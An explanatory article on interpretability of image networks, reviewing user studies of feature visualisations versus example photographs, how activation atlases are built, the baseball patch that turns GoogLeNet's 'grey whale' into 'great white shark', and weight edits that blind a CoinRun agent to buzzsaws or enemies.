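In experiments, feature visualisations have helped people predict which photographs will activate part of a network, but example photographs have worked about as well or better. The experiments comparing them tested single channels, whereas a grid cell combines every channel active at one position. There seems to be no published user study of a whole activation grid. The strongest practical success comes from a related display, the activation atlas, which led researchers to predict correctly that pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a whale would make GoogLeNet label the image "great white shark".

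### Choosing the photograph that activates a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activations of channels in GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The example images were either feature visualisations or photographs. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

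| Examples shown | With feature visualisations | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% correct | 92% correct |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

People who saw no examples did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the synthetic pictures clearly contained useful information. But people did better with photographs, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay participants. Channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

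The version with one strong example is the most similar to a grid, which has one picture per cell and no examples of what leaves the layer inactive. People got more than a third of those trials wrong, even though the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. But someone looking at a grid can also see the original photograph and the neighbouring cells, which may make a picture easier to interpret.

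Photographs may have an unfair advantage here because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defended this choice, arguing that people mostly want to explain how networks respond to natural images.

More seriously, people can sometimes choose correctly by elimination. If all the weak examples show corn, the photograph without corn is probably the right answer, whatever the channel responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the strong examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The weak examples may therefore account for some of the 82% in the first experiment. Elimination can't explain the 64%, because those participants saw no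 weak examples.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

If a picture shows what causes a channel to respond, people should be able to use it to predict what happens when that thing is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet, then covered part of each copy with a 90-pixel square, placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

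Each condition had 50 participants from a crowdsourcing site. The table also includes two simple rules that don't require any examples.

| What people saw, or the rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| No examples | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other variants | 66–67% |
| Rule: choose the copy with the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose covered area varied less | 63% |

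The synthetic pictures raised accuracy by about seven points compared with no examples and by four compared with the best simple rule, but they had no significant advantage over photographs. This is evidence against a common argument for optimised pictures, which is that they isolate what causes a response, while photographs also include things that merely accompany it. If that difference were large, it should have appeared in this task.

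Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, took the same test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The square may have worked poorly for some channels because its size and shape are fixed, and it may cover only part of what the channel responds to. Results also varied a lot between channels. One easy channel seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on many others people did only slightly better than chance.

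The choice of squares also affects the results. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a similar experiment with output units, which stand for whole classes. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no pictures were right in 83% of trials. They could presumably guess that covering the main object would matter most, so the researchers made the choice harder for the main study. The main study compared Olah-style pictures, two versions of a newer method called MACO, and no pictures. MACO optimises where the waves in an image line up but keeps their strengths fixed at those of a typical photograph. *Sparks of Explainability* analyses the answers of 174 participants and reports that the kind of picture significantly affected how often they were right.

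### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

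No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs for every network that had them. The researchers made none for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

They also tested people on a slightly harder version of the task for two networks. This version used somewhat less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, instead of those that activated the unit most and least. With synthetic pictures, accuracy fell almost to chance. People had learned something about the unit's most extreme responses but very little about its weaker ones. This matters for activation grids because an ordinary photograph rarely brings many of a layer's channels close to their maximum. A cell's picture exaggerates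 whatever channels were active, so it may resemble the extreme cases more than the response it is supposed to explain.

Newer studies have used other tasks. Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and showed people individual features. Participants either clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The 377 participants whose answers counted worked from a MACO picture, nine photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those photographs.

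The median score for clicking (where 50 is chance) ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on labelled images. People did better with networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas, but six networks are too few to establish why. Participants saw all three aids together, so we can't tell how much the synthetic pictures contributed.

Confidence was a poor measure of understanding. People describing DINOv2's features were the most confident, at 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions agreed the least. *VITAL* also includes a user study and concludes that its pictures were more understandable than those of earlier methods. Pictures that people find understandable don't necessarily help them predict anything, so it's worth measuring understandability and prediction separately.

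### How an activation atlas is built

An activation atlas shows what a layer responds to across many photographs. Carter and colleagues built theirs for GoogLeNet like this:

1. Run a million photographs from the network's training set through it, and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use a dimensionality-reduction program, such as UMAP or t-SNE, to place the million vectors on a flat map so that similar vectors are usually close together.
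3. Divide the map into squares and average the vectors in each square.
4. Make one feature visualisation for each average, using the score that gives more weight to the angle.
5. Average the attribution scores in each square too, and label the square with the class it supports most.

Neighbouring squares on this map contain similar activation vectors, which may come from opposite corners of unrelated images, so a square's position on the map doesn't show where in a photograph its vectors came from.

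Averaging makes a million vectors manageable, but the average may be a vector that no photograph produced. If a square contains the vectors (4, 0) and (2, 2), its picture is made for their average, (3, 1). The layout also depends on the program and its settings, and a badly chosen square size can hide important features. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the vectors with standard clustering methods instead, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

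### The baseball and the whale

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues kept only the vectors that contributed strongly to either class and arranged the vectors' pictures by the difference between the two attribution scores. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball. In the network's last module, the same kind of picture supported several classes of ball, "baseball" most strongly.

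Researchers suspected that one detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, a baseball should count as evidence for a shark. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball larger, the answer became "baseball".

Other pairs of classes led to similar predictions. In a comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a picture associated with "steam locomotive" appeared on the "scuba diver" side, apparently because the network used the same detectors for locomotives and air tanks. In a comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the "wok" side but closer to the middle, where the difference in attribution is smaller. Adding noodles to an image of a frying pan lowered the original class's score less than the other patches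 did, as that smaller difference would suggest.

A few striking examples could be luck, so sets of ten patches were tested on 1,000 training images for each class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image raised the rate to about 1 in 2. The second rate is less impressive than it seems, because trying several placements gives every patch more chances to succeed.

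A patch might also work by covering up evidence for the original class. To check for this, Carter and colleagues compared each patch with a patch of random noise, which covers the same evidence without adding a baseball. The relevant measure is how much more often the baseball produces the predicted answer than the noise does.

The researchers acknowledged that many comparisons between classes don't reveal any such patches, that some of the pictures have no effect when pasted in, and that they tested only one network. Optimising a patch directly is a better way to fool the network, but the atlas was useful because it revealed these mistakes before anyone knew to look for them.

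The test supports the claim that baseballs count towards "great white shark". It is weaker evidence that the stitching is responsible, because the patch also added a round white object. Pasting in a ball without stitching would help separate the two. The prediction depended on attribution scores as well as pictures, so we can't credit the pictures alone.

### Editing the network instead of the image

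Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation of a network they had trained to play CoinRun by changing its weights. Their display resembled an activation grid with attribution, but it used patches from real game frames. Optimised pictures of this network's hidden layers showed only featureless clouds of colour, and nothing they tried made a noticeable difference to those pictures.

Their display suggested that one direction in a hidden layer stood for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left. To make the network blind to a direction v, they edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored that part of every activation vector h:

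h after the edit = h − (h·v / |v|²) × v

For example, if v = (1, 1) and h = (5, 3), then h·v = 8 and |v|² = 2, so the edit subtracts 4 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). The dot product of the result with v is zero, so it has no component along v.

They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

| Cause of failure | Original | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to enemies moving left |
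|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. If the edits had simply damaged the network, the other kinds of failure should have risen too. The one exception came after the second edit, when collisions with enemies moving right also rose, possibly because enemies can change direction.

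The interpretation was incomplete, though. The edit increased failures only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, because the network had other ways to detect them.

### Why a confirmed prediction is better evidence

A convincing picture is weak evidence for an interpretation because people would often find the picture convincing even if the interpretation were wrong. Suppose a correct interpretation comes with a convincing picture 90% of the time and an incorrect one 60% of the time. If we start out undecided, seeing a convincing picture should make us only 60% sure, since 90 ÷ (90 + 60) = 0.6. Now suppose an intervention has the predicted effect 80% of the time if the interpretation is correct and 5% of the time if it isn't. Again starting undecided, we should be about 94% sure after seeing that effect, since 80 ÷ (80 + 5) ≈ 0.94.

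These percentages are invented, but they show why the prediction has to be likely to fail if the interpretation is wrong. Almost anyone would expect a dog's score to fall when we cover the dog, even without seeing a grid, so predicting that is not a good test. Predicting that a baseball will change the network's answer from whale to shark is a better one because hardly anyone would expect it.
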